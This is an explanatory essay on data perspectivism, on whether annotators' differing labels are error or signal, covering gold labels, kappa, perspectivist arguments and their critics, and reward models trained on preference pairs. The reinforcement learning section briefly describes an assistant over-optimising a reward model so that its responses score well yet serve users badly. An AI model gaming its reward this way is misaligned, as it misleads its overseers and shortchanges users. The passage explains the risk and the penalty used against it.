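# Data perspectivism and human label variation: the case against a single correct label, and whether reward models can do without one

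## What is a gold label, and what is lost in making one?

Data perspectivism is the position in machine learning that when people label the same item differently, researchers should collect and use the differing labels, because much of the difference is information. It opposes the long-standing practice of merging everyone's answers into one and treating the result as the truth.

In supervised learning, developers train a model on examples that people, called annotators, have already labelled. A spam filter, for instance, learns from emails that annotators have marked as spam or legitimate. The single label that a dataset gives as correct for an item is its gold label. Developers train the model to reproduce the gold labels on one part of the data, then test it on a part they held back and report how often its output matches the gold labels there.

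In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, a paper on natural language processing, Plank (2022) calls reliance on a single gold label a crucial assumption of today's learning systems. She thinks the assumption makes sense where people nearly all agree, as they would on whether a picture contains a bird. It makes less sense for judging whether a comment is toxic, where people often disagree. She uses the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between annotators' labels, as opposed to mistakes caused by inattention.

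### From label scheme to test score

Researchers produce gold labels through a fairly standard process. They first fix a label scheme, the list of labels annotators may choose from, and write guidelines that explain when each label applies. The guidelines can run to many pages for a difficult linguistic task, but they often fit on the annotation screen for crowdsourced work, where strangers do small paid tasks online. Several annotators then label each item, ideally starting with a small batch, and the researchers measure how well they agree. If agreement is poor, the researchers rewrite the guidelines, retrain the annotators or dismiss some of them, and try another batch. Once satisfied, they merge the labels for each item into a single gold label, a step called aggregation, usually by majority vote. They then use the gold labels for training and testing.

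This is the recommended practice, as *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) describes it from the literature. What researchers report doing is patchier. The study reviewed 591 papers that introduced text datasets. Of those with human annotators, only 52% reported any measure of agreement. Among the datasets where merging labels applied, 34% used a majority vote, and for 46% the researchers did not clearly explain how they arrived at one label. Klie coded the papers alone, which is a limitation in a study of annotation quality. The sample also leans towards popular datasets from leading conferences, so practice across the field is probably worse. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, still presents the majority vote as a common way to turn annotation into training data.

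Suppose five people judge whether an online comment is toxic. Three say yes and two say no. By majority vote, the gold label is "toxic", and the dataset keeps only that label. The researchers could instead record a soft label, which is a probability distribution based on the share of annotators who chose each option, here 0.6 for "toxic" and 0.4 for "not toxic". Or they could store all five votes with a code for each voter. A dataset that keeps every annotator's label is called disaggregated.

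### What the vote discards

The first loss is the size of the majority. A comment that all five annotators found toxic gets the same gold label as one that only three found toxic, so the training labels don't distinguish a plain insult from a borderline joke. In testing, a model that labels the borderline comment "not toxic" gets no credit, although two of the five annotators gave the same answer.

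The gold label also hides how much depended on which five people happened to take part. Imagine that 60% of all potential annotators would call the comment toxic. A fresh panel of five, drawn at random, would then produce a majority for "toxic" only about 68% of the time, and nearly one panel in three would produce the opposite gold label. (A soft label based on five votes is a rough estimate too, for the same reason.)

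Gold labels and soft labels also leave out who dissented. If the same two people are in the minority on comment after comment, they may share a view that the other three do not, or they may both be careless. Only disaggregated data can reveal this pattern. Klie and colleagues repeat a warning from earlier work that majority voting may drown out valid minority voices, and they recommend that researchers publish the raw labels alongside the merged ones.

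How much this matters depends on how often people disagree, and one widely used dataset gives some indication. For *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) collected about 570,000 pairs of sentences, each labelled by whether the first sentence makes the second definitely true (entailment), definitely false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). For roughly 57,000 of the pairs, they added four more labels to the one from the person who wrote the second sentence, and used any label with at least three of the five votes as the gold label.

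In one pair, the first sentence describes a smiling woman in a costume with an umbrella, and the second describes a happy woman in a fairy costume with an umbrella. Three annotators chose neutral, one entailment and one contradiction, so the gold label is neutral. All five annotators agreed on 58.3% of the pairs that went through this check, and no label got three votes on 2.0%. The remaining pairs, about 40%, have a gold label that at least one annotator did not choose.

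Bowman and colleagues called the overall rate of agreement extremely high and attributed the remaining disagreement partly to the limits of crowdsourcing and partly to uncertainty in the task itself. They kept the 2.0% of pairs without a gold label in the published corpus, marked with a dash, but left them out of both training and evaluation. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017), a successor with more varied texts, applied the same three-vote rule and told users to leave the unresolved pairs out of standard evaluations. The pairs on which people disagreed most therefore do not affect a model's score on either corpus.

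### Why low agreement came to mean bad data

A raw percentage is a poor measure of agreement because people can agree by chance. *Assessing agreement on classification tasks* (Carletta, 1996), which brought a correction for chance into computational linguistics, illustrates this with two annotators who label at random. If they choose between two equally common categories, they will agree half the time. If both use one category 95% of the time, they will agree on 90.5% of items.

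The correction comes from content analysis, the systematic coding of texts in the social sciences. For two annotators its best-known form is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when the annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than luck would produce. It falls below 0 when they agree less often than that. Take two annotators who each judge the same 100 comments:

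| | Second annotator: toxic | Second annotator: not toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: toxic | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| First annotator: not toxic | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

They agree on 40 + 30 = 70 comments, so observed agreement is 0.70. Each chose "toxic" 55 times. If they had voted independently at those rates, both would have chosen "toxic" on 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025 of the comments and "not toxic" on 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025, so chance agreement is 0.505. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505), or about 0.39.

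Whether a value of 0.39 is good enough depends on the scale. Carletta reported the conventions of Klaus Krippendorff, a theorist of content analysis, under which a value above 0.8 counts as good reliability and one between 0.67 and 0.8 allows tentative conclusions. Other linguistics papers took these thresholds from her. *A Corpus-Based Investigation of Definite Description Use*, for example, applies them to how people classify phrases beginning with "the". A value of 0.39 fails by that standard but counts as "fair" on another popular scale, which the statisticians Landis and Koch published in 1977. Klie and colleagues consider all such cut-offs arbitrary, with no theoretical foundation.

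Carletta had a sound reason for wanting a high value, since nobody can hope to reproduce a study's results if different people cannot agree on the judgments behind them. For training data there is a further argument, which rests on the usually unstated premise that every comment has one right answer. Two annotators who disagree then cannot both be right. If the two in the table make mistakes equally often and independently, 70% agreement implies that each is wrong on about 18% of the comments, and anyone who trains a model on either person's labels trains it on those mistakes too. Low kappa means bad data under this premise, but without it the same table could come from two careful people who make no mistakes and simply find different things toxic.

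Carletta held that the kind of subjective coding she was discussing has no real experts. She criticised an earlier study for measuring annotators against the majority opinion, because this assumes that the majority is always right. Klie and colleagues also say that low agreement does not necessarily mean low-quality labels, because some tasks are subjective.

Agreement can also be low on questions of fact. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, cite medical kappas of 0.25 for grading ovarian cancer slides and 0.29 for detecting ischaemia, a restricted blood supply. A patient presumably either has ischaemia or does not, so when two doctors disagree about it, one of them is wrong. Kappa can be equally low for the toxic comment, so the number alone cannot distinguish the two cases. The usual remedies of stricter guidelines,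 retraining and removing contested items cannot distinguish them either, because they all tend to raise kappa whether the disagreement came from carelessness or from a difference of judgment.

### Preference pairs and reward models

Labels of this kind suit questions with a short list of possible answers. A request such as "Write a kind reply to my landlord" has no such list, so chatbot developers collect comparisons of responses instead. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three basic steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests, then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, and finally use the reward model to adjust the language model. In current practice this is one stage among several, since developers also train on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Human preferences matter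 most for style and other qualities that are hard to quantify.

Each data point is a preference pair, which consists of two responses to the same prompt and annotators' judgments of which is better. Annotators disagree on these judgments too. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to text, reports significant disagreement even between labellers who understood the task similarly and were trying to be consistent.

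A reward model is a model trained on such pairs to score responses. It is usually a language model with a small extra component that outputs a single number for a prompt and a response together. The Bradley-Terry formula connects these numbers to people's choices. If responses A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(r_A − r_B)

where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), a function that turns any number into a probability. With equal scores the probability is 0.5. If A leads by 1 it is about 0.73, and if A leads by 2 it is about 0.88. Only the difference counts, so adding 10 to both scores changes nothing.

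In training, the developers adjust the reward model to raise the probability that the formula gives to the response the annotators chose in each pair. They do this by minimising the negative logarithm of that probability, which is about 0.13 if the chosen response already leads by 2 and about 2.13 if it trails by 2, so the pairs that the reward model gets badly wrong change it most. A three-to-two preference for A corresponds to a lead of about 0.41, though what a reward model learns from split votes depends partly on whether the developers took a majority vote first. The formula has no term for the person judging, so each response has the same score for everybody.

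The last step is reinforcement learning, which means training by reward. The assistant generates responses to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the assistant so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Because the score is only a stand-in for what people want, an assistant that chases it too hard can end up with responses that score well and serve users badly. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty that grows as the assistant's behaviour moves away from that of the model it started from:

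objective = average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is normally the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Developers choose β, and a larger value keeps the assistant closer to its starting point and reduces the reward model's influence.

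## What do perspectivists claim, and what do their critics answer?

Perspectivists agree that researchers should learn something from annotators' differing answers. They give several reasons, and a reader can accept some and reject the rest. Most of the arguments come from a handful of texts published between 2015 and 2022, and critics mostly respond to the same texts.

### From crowd truth to human label variation

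The earliest of these texts, Aroyo and Welty's *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), came out of research on crowdsourcing. It lists seven "myths" about human annotation and traces most of them to an outdated ideal of truth. Two of the myths are that every example has a single correct interpretation, and that disagreement is bad, so researchers should avoid or reduce it. Aroyo and Welty proposed "crowd truth" instead, the idea that when many people interpret the same sentence, the spread of their answers gives a useful picture of the range of reasonable interpretations. They also made a much broader claim, that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative and has most to do with agreement and consensus. Their method doesn't depend on this claim, because a researcher can find the spread of answers useful and still believe that some of the answers are wrong.

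Five years later Valerio Basile, of the University of Turin, made a narrower argument about subjective tasks in *It's the End of the Gold Standard as we Know it* (Basile, 2020). He calls a task subjective if something about the judges inherently influences their judgment. On an objective task the judgment depends only on the thing judged, so different people's answers should match, apart from a little noise. Deciding whether a word is a noun or a verb is nearly objective, and when annotators differ it is usually because someone read the rules differently or made a mistake. Judging whether language is offensive is much more subjective, and Basile argues that in such cases all the annotators' opinions are correct. He proposes that people who build a dataset give equal consideration to labels that differ because opinions differ, publish every individual label, and test models for highly subjective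 tasks on those individual labels.

Basile supported this with a simulation. Ten artificial annotators, in two groups of five with different "backgrounds", labelled 1,000 items with a 0 or a 1. A difficulty setting controlled how often an annotator gave the wrong label, and a subjectivity setting controlled how many items got a label that depended on the annotator's group. Basile raised each setting from 0 to 0.4 in steps of 0.1, trained a small neural network on the majority labels each time, and measured its accuracy on items he had held back. Accuracy fell as difficulty rose, but the link weakened as subjectivity went up. A mediocre score could therefore mean that the annotators had made mistakes or that they had disagreed. When he instead trained and tested a separate network on each annotator's labels and averaged the ten scores, accuracy followed difficulty much more closely.

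The result depends partly on the simulation's design. If the two groups give opposite labels to a subjective item, the vote is five to five unless an annotator makes a mistake, so either that mistake or a tie-break decides the gold label. The simulation also assumes that people with different backgrounds can give different and equally correct answers, which is the point in dispute. Basile presents it as an illustration on clean data, and it works well as one, but it is not evidence about real annotators.

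In 2021 Basile and 24 others turned the idea into a public appeal, the Perspectivist Data Manifesto. *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* (Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2024), a survey with several of the same authors, lists the manifesto's requests to researchers. They should not publish datasets with merged labels alone. They should recommend perspectivist methods to colleagues and in footnotes to their papers, and send in links to relevant literature and to datasets with individual labels. The signatories justify these modest requests in strong terms, writing that aggregation and harmonisation (settling differences by discussion) "destroy any personal opinion, nuance, and rich linguistic knowledge" that annotators bring from their different backgrounds. Valette (2024) quotes this sentence in *What Does Perspectivism Mean* to criticise the position.

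The same year, Basile and colleagues named data perspectivism, extended it from language to fields such as medicine, and divided it into a weak and a strong form.

Plank then drew together work from research communities that had had little contact, and argued that differences between annotators affect data, training and evaluation. She prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be right. In one of her examples, someone asks, "Hey. Everything ok?", and gets the indirect answer, "I'm just mad at my agent." One annotator may read that as a no and another may read it as a yes because nothing serious has happened, and neither has to think the other is wrong.

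Plank's term "human label variation" covers disagreement that comes from ambiguous items, unsure annotators and questions with several correct answers, but not from slips of attention. A researcher who calls a difference "variation" has therefore already decided that it isn't a mistake. Plank lists telling errors from signal as an important open challenge and asks for theoretical work on how an error differs from a hard case.

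### Four claims that come apart

Plank's central claim, that many items have more than one plausible label, is descriptive, and researchers can test it on each dataset. Someone who accepts it can still use a majority vote. A website's moderators, for example, may know that reasonable people disagree about a comment, but they still have to remove it or leave it up.

Perspectivists claim that models improve when developers keep the individual labels. Basile cites his own group's work on hate speech, in which a classifier that took account of several annotator viewpoints, including minority ones, did better than the alternatives. Two years later, Plank wrote more cautiously that training directly on unmerged labels had so far shown more promise for images than for language, and that evidence was scarce.

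The practical claim could hold even if every difference between annotators were a mistake. Basile and colleagues suggest that a model could learn typical human errors and, for instance, warn a doctor that other doctors often misread scans of this kind. They also list giving a voice to people who hold a minority view as a benefit. The same minority label can hardly be both a typical error and a neglected view, so someone has to decide which it is before either benefit is available.

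That second benefit is part of an ethical claim, that majority voting silences minorities. Basile and colleagues want to avoid presenting a majority group's opinion as objective advice, and they are also thinking of people who feel intimidated in group discussions. Someone who firmly believes in correct labels can share this worry. Suppose that a phrase is in fact used as a slur, and that mainly the people it targets know this. A majority vote then produces a false label, because the other annotators outvote those who know best.

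*The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes how an annotator who disagrees with the others comes to look unreliable. If researchers treat the average label as the truth, anyone far from it is biased in the statistical sense, but not necessarily prejudiced. An annotator from an affected community may know more than the others about the context, and the average label may be the one that reflects prejudice.

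Perspectivists also make an epistemic claim, that a single truth is the wrong assumption for some tasks. Basile makes this claim about subjective tasks, and Aroyo and Welty make it about nearly everything. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) still support the strong version. In their review of annotation research from 2020 to 2025, they write that the whole idea of ground truth rests on a "positivistic fallacy", roughly the mistake of treating people's judgments as measurements of a fact that exists independently of them.

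Perspectivists could drop the epistemic claim and lose very little. The descriptive claim requires only that several labels be plausible, the practical claim requires better test results, and the slur example shows that the ethical claim doesn't depend on the epistemic one either. Someone might also accept the epistemic claim and see no injustice. Perhaps no pun is objectively funny, but hardly anyone suffers if a majority vote decides which puns are labeled funny in a dataset.

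### Weak and strong perspectivism

In weak perspectivism, as Basile and colleagues define it, researchers collect as many labels from as many people as they can, then reduce them to one label per item, usually by some kind of vote. In strong perspectivism, they keep all the labels during training or testing. Frenda and colleagues use "weak" slightly differently, for work that stops at collecting and analysing individual labels.

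Weak perspectivism can resemble an ordinary majority vote with more people, differing mainly in how large a majority the researchers require. Basile and colleagues suggest at least twelve raters for a yes-or-no question, enough for a statistically significant majority. By the usual 5% standard, at least ten of the twelve must agree, because twelve people tossing coins would split nine to three or more unevenly about 15% of the time. Five raters can never meet this standard, because even a unanimous result would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

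If no such majority emerges, one method that they class as weakly perspectivist is to discard the item. This is hard to reconcile with the manifesto, whose signatories wanted to preserve disagreements such as a seven-to-five split among twelve people. Plank counts both merging and discarding as ways to "resolve" variation, and contrasts them with methods that embrace it. Basile and colleagues even accept a meeting of experts that ends in one agreed position, provided that everybody could speak. The manifesto's signatories would call that harmonisation. Weak perspectivism is mainly a way to get more accurate gold labels, and someone who accepts only the practical claim of the four could adopt it.

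The simplest strong method copies each item once per label. A comment that three of five annotators found toxic then appears in the training data three times as "toxic" and twice as "not toxic", and standard software can handle the result. Basile and colleagues describe this method as strong perspectivism in their text but list it as weak in their table of methods, so the boundary between the two is not sharp. Other strong methods use soft labels, or train one model to predict both the majority label and each annotator's own label.

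Basile and colleagues propose an "intersubjectivity spectrum" to help researchers choose between the two forms. They distrust the words "objective" and "subjective", because people tend to hear them as "good" and "bad". On their spectrum both are extremes that no real judgment reaches. People share a language and a culture, so no judgment is wholly subjective, and every judgment or measurement, even a sensor's, happens in particular circumstances, so none is wholly objective. A phenomenon is highly intersubjective if raters rarely differ on it. As agreement falls, researchers should ask whether keeping several labels would preserve individual expression or make the data less reliable.

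Like kappa, the spectrum doesn't show why people disagree. A cancer slide that pathologists find hard to grade may end up beside a joke that some people find offensive, although Basile separated difficulty from subjectivity in 2020. The slide and the joke call for opposite treatment. For medical cases with low agreement, Basile and colleagues themselves suggest giving more weight to the most reliable raters, which would make no sense for the joke if every opinion about it is correct. Researchers therefore need to know the cause of disagreement to choose between weak and strong perspectivism. Basile and colleagues partly acknowledge this, listing as open problems how to build models that can separate subjectivity from error and whether that is possible at all.

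In a shorter version of the paper for a 2023 conference, Basile and colleagues added figures on how badly majority labels can represent the people who produced them. In a study of emotion recognition, raters agreed with the majority less than half the time on average. In a study of 427 medical images, none of the 13 radiologists agreed with the majority on more than 89% of the images. They conclude that in both studies the majority label represented everybody poorly, or matched the judgment of very few. That conclusion is fair for the first study but too strong for the second, where the closest radiologist matched the majority on about 89% of the images and some of the remaining differences may be misreadings.

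### What the proposal costs

Basile and colleagues concede three shortcomings. Using several raters takes money and time, which may be prohibitive in medicine or for very large datasets. Most standard learning methods expect one label per item, so developers may have to design new ones. Models are also harder to evaluate without a single right answer. Researchers can evaluate them against the majority label, but Basile and colleagues admit that this may be inappropriate for strongly subjective tasks.

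Plank partly answers the problem of cost with the hypothesis that developers might need fewer items if each came with a richer set of labels. She also asks researchers to release individual labels, even if only for a small part of a dataset, and cites findings that small amounts of such data can help.

When Plank wrote, nobody had solved the evaluation problem, and she found that most papers proposing new methods for learning from varied labels still tested them against gold labels. Fleisig and colleagues think the cause is more than habit, because a model usually has to produce one answer and researchers have few ways to judge a single answer except by comparing it with a merged label. Perspectivists who test their models this way are using a standard they reject.

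### Who does the labelling, and under what conditions?

Valette, of Inalco, a language institute in Paris, welcomes the interest in varied interpretations but thinks perspectivists have overlooked the main ethical problem, which is how the industry organises annotation work. He compares it with the "scientific management" of Frederick Taylor, who broke factory work into small, closely supervised tasks. A project manager writes the guidelines, a curator trains the annotators and checks their work, and the annotators follow the rules, sometimes without knowing what the data is for. The work is repetitive and solitary, the pay is poor, and some of the material is hateful. Valette objects that the manifesto's signatories, who mention pay in a footnote, defend annotators' opinions against the majority vote but leave these working conditions in place.

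He is right that a manifesto making an ethical appeal on annotators' behalf should include more about how employers treat them. But this is not a reason to merge labels, because a gold-label project can hire the same people on the same terms, and it also discards some of their answers.

Valette raises a more awkward point for perspectivists, that hard working conditions can themselves cause variation. An annotator who has worked for hours may click whatever ends the task soonest, and researchers who keep every label on principle will store that click as a perspective. Basile and colleagues partly address this by recommending that researchers report what incentives the raters had and how long the work took, and, for critical fields such as medicine and law, where and under what conditions the raters worked. They also suggest asking raters how confident they are in each label. Later users of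 the data could then check whether unusual answers came from people in a hurry, but these measures would not raise the raters' pay.

Fleisig and colleagues add ways to catch careless annotators without penalizing those who disagree. Researchers can include items that they assume nobody could reasonably disagree about, or give the same person an item twice to see whether the answer changes. An annotator who fails these tests is probably careless, while one who passes and is still in the minority probably has a different view.

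Valette would rather drop most hand labelling. He wants researchers to build their collections of texts carefully, analyse them statistically, and use labels the texts already carry, such as the ratings that accompany comments. Instead of paying workers to judge hateful posts one at a time, researchers could collect everything by an author they have identified as a habitual hater. This would spare annotators much distress, but someone would still have to make the disputed judgment of who counts as a habitual hater. A rating is also one person's opinion, usually the writer's, and isn't evidence of how others read the text.

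### Whose perspectives count?

Fleisig and colleagues are much closer to the perspectivists. They agree that differing labels often carry information, but they complain that perspectivists have replaced some old assumptions and left others unexamined.

Demographic groups may not account for most disagreement. Fleisig and colleagues cite a hate speech study in which gender, age, education and sexual orientation alone did not predict disagreement well. In another study, race mattered but gender and education did not, while people's social media use and their opinion on whether toxic content is a problem greatly improved predictions. Language can matter too. Some Venezuelan workers' image labels looked like errors because the Spanish translation of a word covered a slightly different set of objects from the English word.

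This evidence also bears on a mocking objection from Valette. Basile and colleagues recommend recruiting raters who differ in origin, culture, expertise and skills. Valette asks why they stop there, since an annotator's answer might equally depend on whether she is happy, tired or hungry, and he warns that each new criterion requires drawing on another science. The reasonable reply is that researchers should record whatever predicts the labels for the task at hand, which they can test.

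The ethical claim depends on recruitment more than the manifesto's requests suggest. Keeping all five labels doesn't help a group with no member on the panel. If a group makes up 10% of the available annotators, a random panel of five will include none of its members 59% of the time. The pool may also be skewed. Fleisig and colleagues cite a 2016 survey which found that American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdsourcing site, were disproportionately white and young. But recruiting more people from minorities gives them extra work and may expose their private information, possibly for a system that serves them no better.

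Even with a well-chosen panel, researchers have to decide how much each view should count. Basile wants all views considered equally. Fleisig and colleagues reply that people are not equally informed about every task or equally affected by a model's decisions. They describe a range from "democratic" to "expert-driven" labelling. Data that requires medical knowledge needs labellers with medical training, whereas every member of a community has a say in its norms. Lived experience can also count as expertise. Fleisig and colleagues ask researchers to choose a point on this range openly, and perspectivists who weight everyone equally by default should do so too.

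Researchers must also decide which answers to rule out. A painting of a bird may reasonably get the label "painting" or "bird", but not "cat". The limits are much harder to set for hate speech, and Fleisig and colleagues find that perspectivists usually leave them unstated. The limits then depend on the answers the annotators happened to give, and someone who thinks the limits are unfair has no stated rule to contest. As part of this decision, researchers must choose whether annotators should give their own view or apply a written standard.

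Giving each user a model that matches his or her own views would not free developers from such choices, because they would still have to decide when personalisation is appropriate. Fleisig and colleagues see its appeal when students at different levels need different explanations of the same science, but they point out that it could also feed a user's belief in misinformation.

### Does the position slide into relativism?

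Valette's most serious charge is that perspectivists confuse truth with sincerity. An annotator who reports her honest reaction is sincere, but that is a fact about her, not about the text. He links this confusion to a postmodern idea that there are many equal truths, and follows other writers in arguing that this idea leads to pseudoscience and post-truth politics. He grants that perspectivists are not offering alternative scientific truths. His main target is Aroyo and Welty, and he observes that only the first of their seven myths concerns truth, while the other six concern method.

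The charge of relativism is fair against Aroyo and Welty, who say outright that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative. Their view also fits poorly with the rest of perspectivism. If truth has most to do with consensus, then a lone dissenter has the weakest claim to it, and a majority vote starts to look like a sensible way to find it. The view gives odd results in medicine as well, since whether a patient's blood supply is adequate doesn't depend on how a panel of doctors votes.

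Most later perspectivists do not go that far. Basile limits the claim that all opinions are correct to highly subjective tasks, and he allows for ordinary mistakes in tasks such as tagging nouns and verbs. Plank thinks a single truth makes sense for questions such as what the capital of Italy is. Basile and colleagues come closer to relativism when they call full objectivity a mirage. Yet they also write of errors, inattention and negligence among raters, which implies that some judgments are worse than others even if none is fully objective.

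Ronald Giere's "perspectival realism" is a philosophical position of this kind. Ashton (2020) summarises it as a middle way which holds that knowledge always depends on a situation, but that people can still refer meaningfully to a single real world. Ashton asks whether it really is a third option or implies a form of relativism that does science no harm.

Much of the dispute goes away once it is clear what a label should record. "This annotator finds the comment offensive" is a factual claim that can be true of one person and false of another without contradiction. Researchers collecting such reactions need sincere answers. But if a site has a clear rule against slurs, two sincere annotators who disagree about whether a comment breaks it cannot both be right. Valette's objection is strong when researchers collect people's reactions and developers then use them as verdicts.

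Annotators seem to distinguish between describing something and judging whether it breaks a rule. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged, for example, whether an outfit matched a description or whether it broke a dress code based on that description. They were less likely to say that a rule had been broken than to say that the features it prohibited were present.

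## How much disagreement is error, and how much is real difference of judgment?

Plank asked for a way to tell mistakes from plausible differences, and several research groups have run experiments to find one. Most used natural language inference, the task of labelling sentence pairs as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Personal taste should matter much less here than in judging whether a joke is offensive, yet people still disagree. The results suggest that error and real differences of judgment each account for a good deal of the disagreement, in proportions that depend heavily on how researchers define an error.

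### Data, task and annotator

In their survey, Xu and Jurgens trace disagreement to the data, the task or the annotator. The data causes it when a text is ambiguous. A post that says only "Nice work", for example, may be sincere or sarcastic. The task can cause it when, for example, researchers replace a yes-or-no question with a finer scale, because two people who both find a comment toxic can still rate it 3 and 4. For the annotator, they cite a finding that moral values influence judgments of offensiveness more than geography or cultural background does.

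These causes interact. "Nice work" is ambiguous if the question is whether the writer is being kind, but clear if the question is whether the post contains a slur.

Xu and Jurgens also separate systematic variation, which a model could learn, from random variation, which it could not. This distinction is useful for building models, but it doesn't separate valid labels from errors. An annotator who has misunderstood the guidelines may make the same mistake on every item, and a model can learn that mistake as easily as it can learn an annotator's moral outlook.

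### More people and more context

If all the disagreement came from random mistakes around one true answer, people's answers would scatter around a single value. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested this in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019). They took 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets and had 50 people on Mechanical Turk rate each pair, using a slider to show how likely the second sentence was to be true, given the first. They then removed 14 workers whose ratings correlated unusually poorly with other people's, and workers with too few usable ratings. This left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. They also rescaled the ratings, since some people use the ends of a slider more than others.

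For each pair, they set ten ratings aside and fitted two statistical models to the rest. One was a single bell curve, the shape they expected from random mistakes around one true answer. The other could use several bell curves if the ratings seemed to form separate clusters. They then checked which model better predicted the ten held-out ratings. The extra curves would improve those predictions only if the clusters reflected a real division of opinion rather than luck.

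In about 20% of the pairs, the flexible model found a second cluster with more than a fifth of the total weight. People disagreed, for instance, about whether "swatting" something has to be forceful. Where the two models differed, the flexible one usually predicted the new ratings better. Most pairs needed only one cluster, so consensus was more common than a split.

A second cluster that reappears in new ratings is good evidence against random carelessness, but weaker evidence that both groups are right, because a confusing sentence can mislead many people in the same way.

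Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also tested whether people disagreed only because they saw sentences in isolation and imagined the missing details differently. They took sentences from Wikipedia and changed one word in each to make a second sentence. Some raters saw only the two words, some saw the two sentences, and some saw the full paragraph around the original. The variance of the ratings rose with more context, from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. When raters saw only the words "boating" and "picnicking", they mostly agreed that one might or might not involve the other. After reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, one group thought the picnicking sentence was false and a smaller group was neutral.

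Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call this part of the study exploratory, because longer texts are more tiring and tired people give more erratic answers. Fatigue should spread the ratings out without dividing them into clusters, so they also measured how much the flexible model improved on the single curve. The improvement rose from 0.11 for words to 0.21 for sentences, but only to 0.22 for paragraphs. The extra spread at paragraph level could therefore be due to fatigue. Still, nothing in the results suggests that more context would make the disagreement go away.

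### A hundred labels per item

In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 new labels for each item in a dataset called ChaosNLI. They chose 1,514 pairs from Bowman and colleagues' corpus and 1,599 from its successor, all with a gold label that had won only three of the original five votes. They also included 1,532 items, not selected for disagreement, from a related task in which people choose the more likely of two explanations for a short sequence of events.

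The new majority label differed from the old gold label on 25% of the pairs from the first corpus and 32% of those from the second. It differed on 11% of the pairs in the related task, where the old gold label came from one person. The first two figures are high because Nie and colleagues picked contested pairs. The known changes are 3.8% and 5.1% of the full sets they picked from, which had about 10,000 pairs each.

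A changed gold label doesn't always mean that people really disagree. In one pair, the first sentence describes a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the second says she is listening to music. Three of the five original annotators chose entailment, but 93 of the 100 new ones chose neutral, presumably because headphones may be silent, so the original panel was unrepresentative. In another pair, a person glides through the air with a huge parachute at sunrise, and the second sentence describes the person as "falling to safety". The new annotators split exactly in half on this pair, between entailment and neutral.

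Nie and colleagues wanted to measure disagreement, so they couldn't use it to identify careless workers. Instead, they used control items on which more than 95% of 50 earlier annotators had given the same answer. Workers had to get five easy ones right before they could start, and 39.9% failed this test for the sentence-pair task. After a short training phase, about one item in ten was a hidden control. They blocked anyone who scored below 75% on these or got four in a row wrong, removing 14.1% of workers at this stage or in training. The remaining workers' average score settled at around 92%.

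That 92% is a rough yardstick for the other items. If attentive workers miss about 8% of easy questions, then about eight in every hundred labels on the other items could be simple mistakes too. The seven people who thought the headphones proved the woman was listening to music may just have slipped, although some of them may have meant it. Slips at this rate can't explain the disagreement over the parachute item.

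### Asking annotators to check themselves

You can't tell from a count of labels whether any particular one was a mistake. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to find out by asking annotators to give reasons for their labels and then, at least a month later, asking them whether those reasons still made sense. The four annotators, Weber-Genzel and Master's students in computational linguistics, worked on 500 random pairs from the part of ChaosNLI based on the second corpus.

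In the first round, each annotator gave every pair one or more labels and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, which produced 1,933 explanations. In the second round, all four annotators saw all the explanations for a pair, including their own, without names. They judged whether each explanation made sense for its label, answering yes, no or "I don't know", for a total of 7,732 judgments.

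Weber-Genzel and colleagues call a label an error if none of the annotators who gave it in the first round approved their own explanation for it in the second. A single approval is enough to keep a label, so the same pair can have several valid labels, whereas the usual discussion between annotators ends with one.

One pair of sentences shows a clear error. The first sentence says that little effort was made to convert local people in Asia to Christianity, despite the presence of the Jesuits, and the second says that the Jesuits' presence helped convert them. All four annotators chose contradiction. One of them also chose entailment, but gave an explanation about a speaker who "does not understand", which is unrelated to either sentence. In the second round, every annotator rejected that explanation, including the one who wrote it.

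In a harder pair, the first sentence says that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the second says that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose neutral because the text gives only a minimum price. One chose contradiction because 5 or 6 cents is not $5, but later rejected this explanation, so the label counts as an error. Two of the other three annotators had accepted the explanation, so the label would have been valid under a rule based on their votes.

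Weber-Genzel and colleagues report results under both rules. The peer check keeps a label if at least one of its explanations convinced two or more of the other three annotators. The table counts each label once per pair, even if several people gave it. Alpha is Krippendorff's measure of agreement, which corrects for chance as kappa does but can handle more than two annotators.

| | Labels | Labels per pair | Alpha |
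|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 878 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| After self-check | 749 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| After peer check | 642 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

By the self-check, 129 of the 878 labels were errors, or 14.7%. By the peer check it would be 236, or 26.9%.

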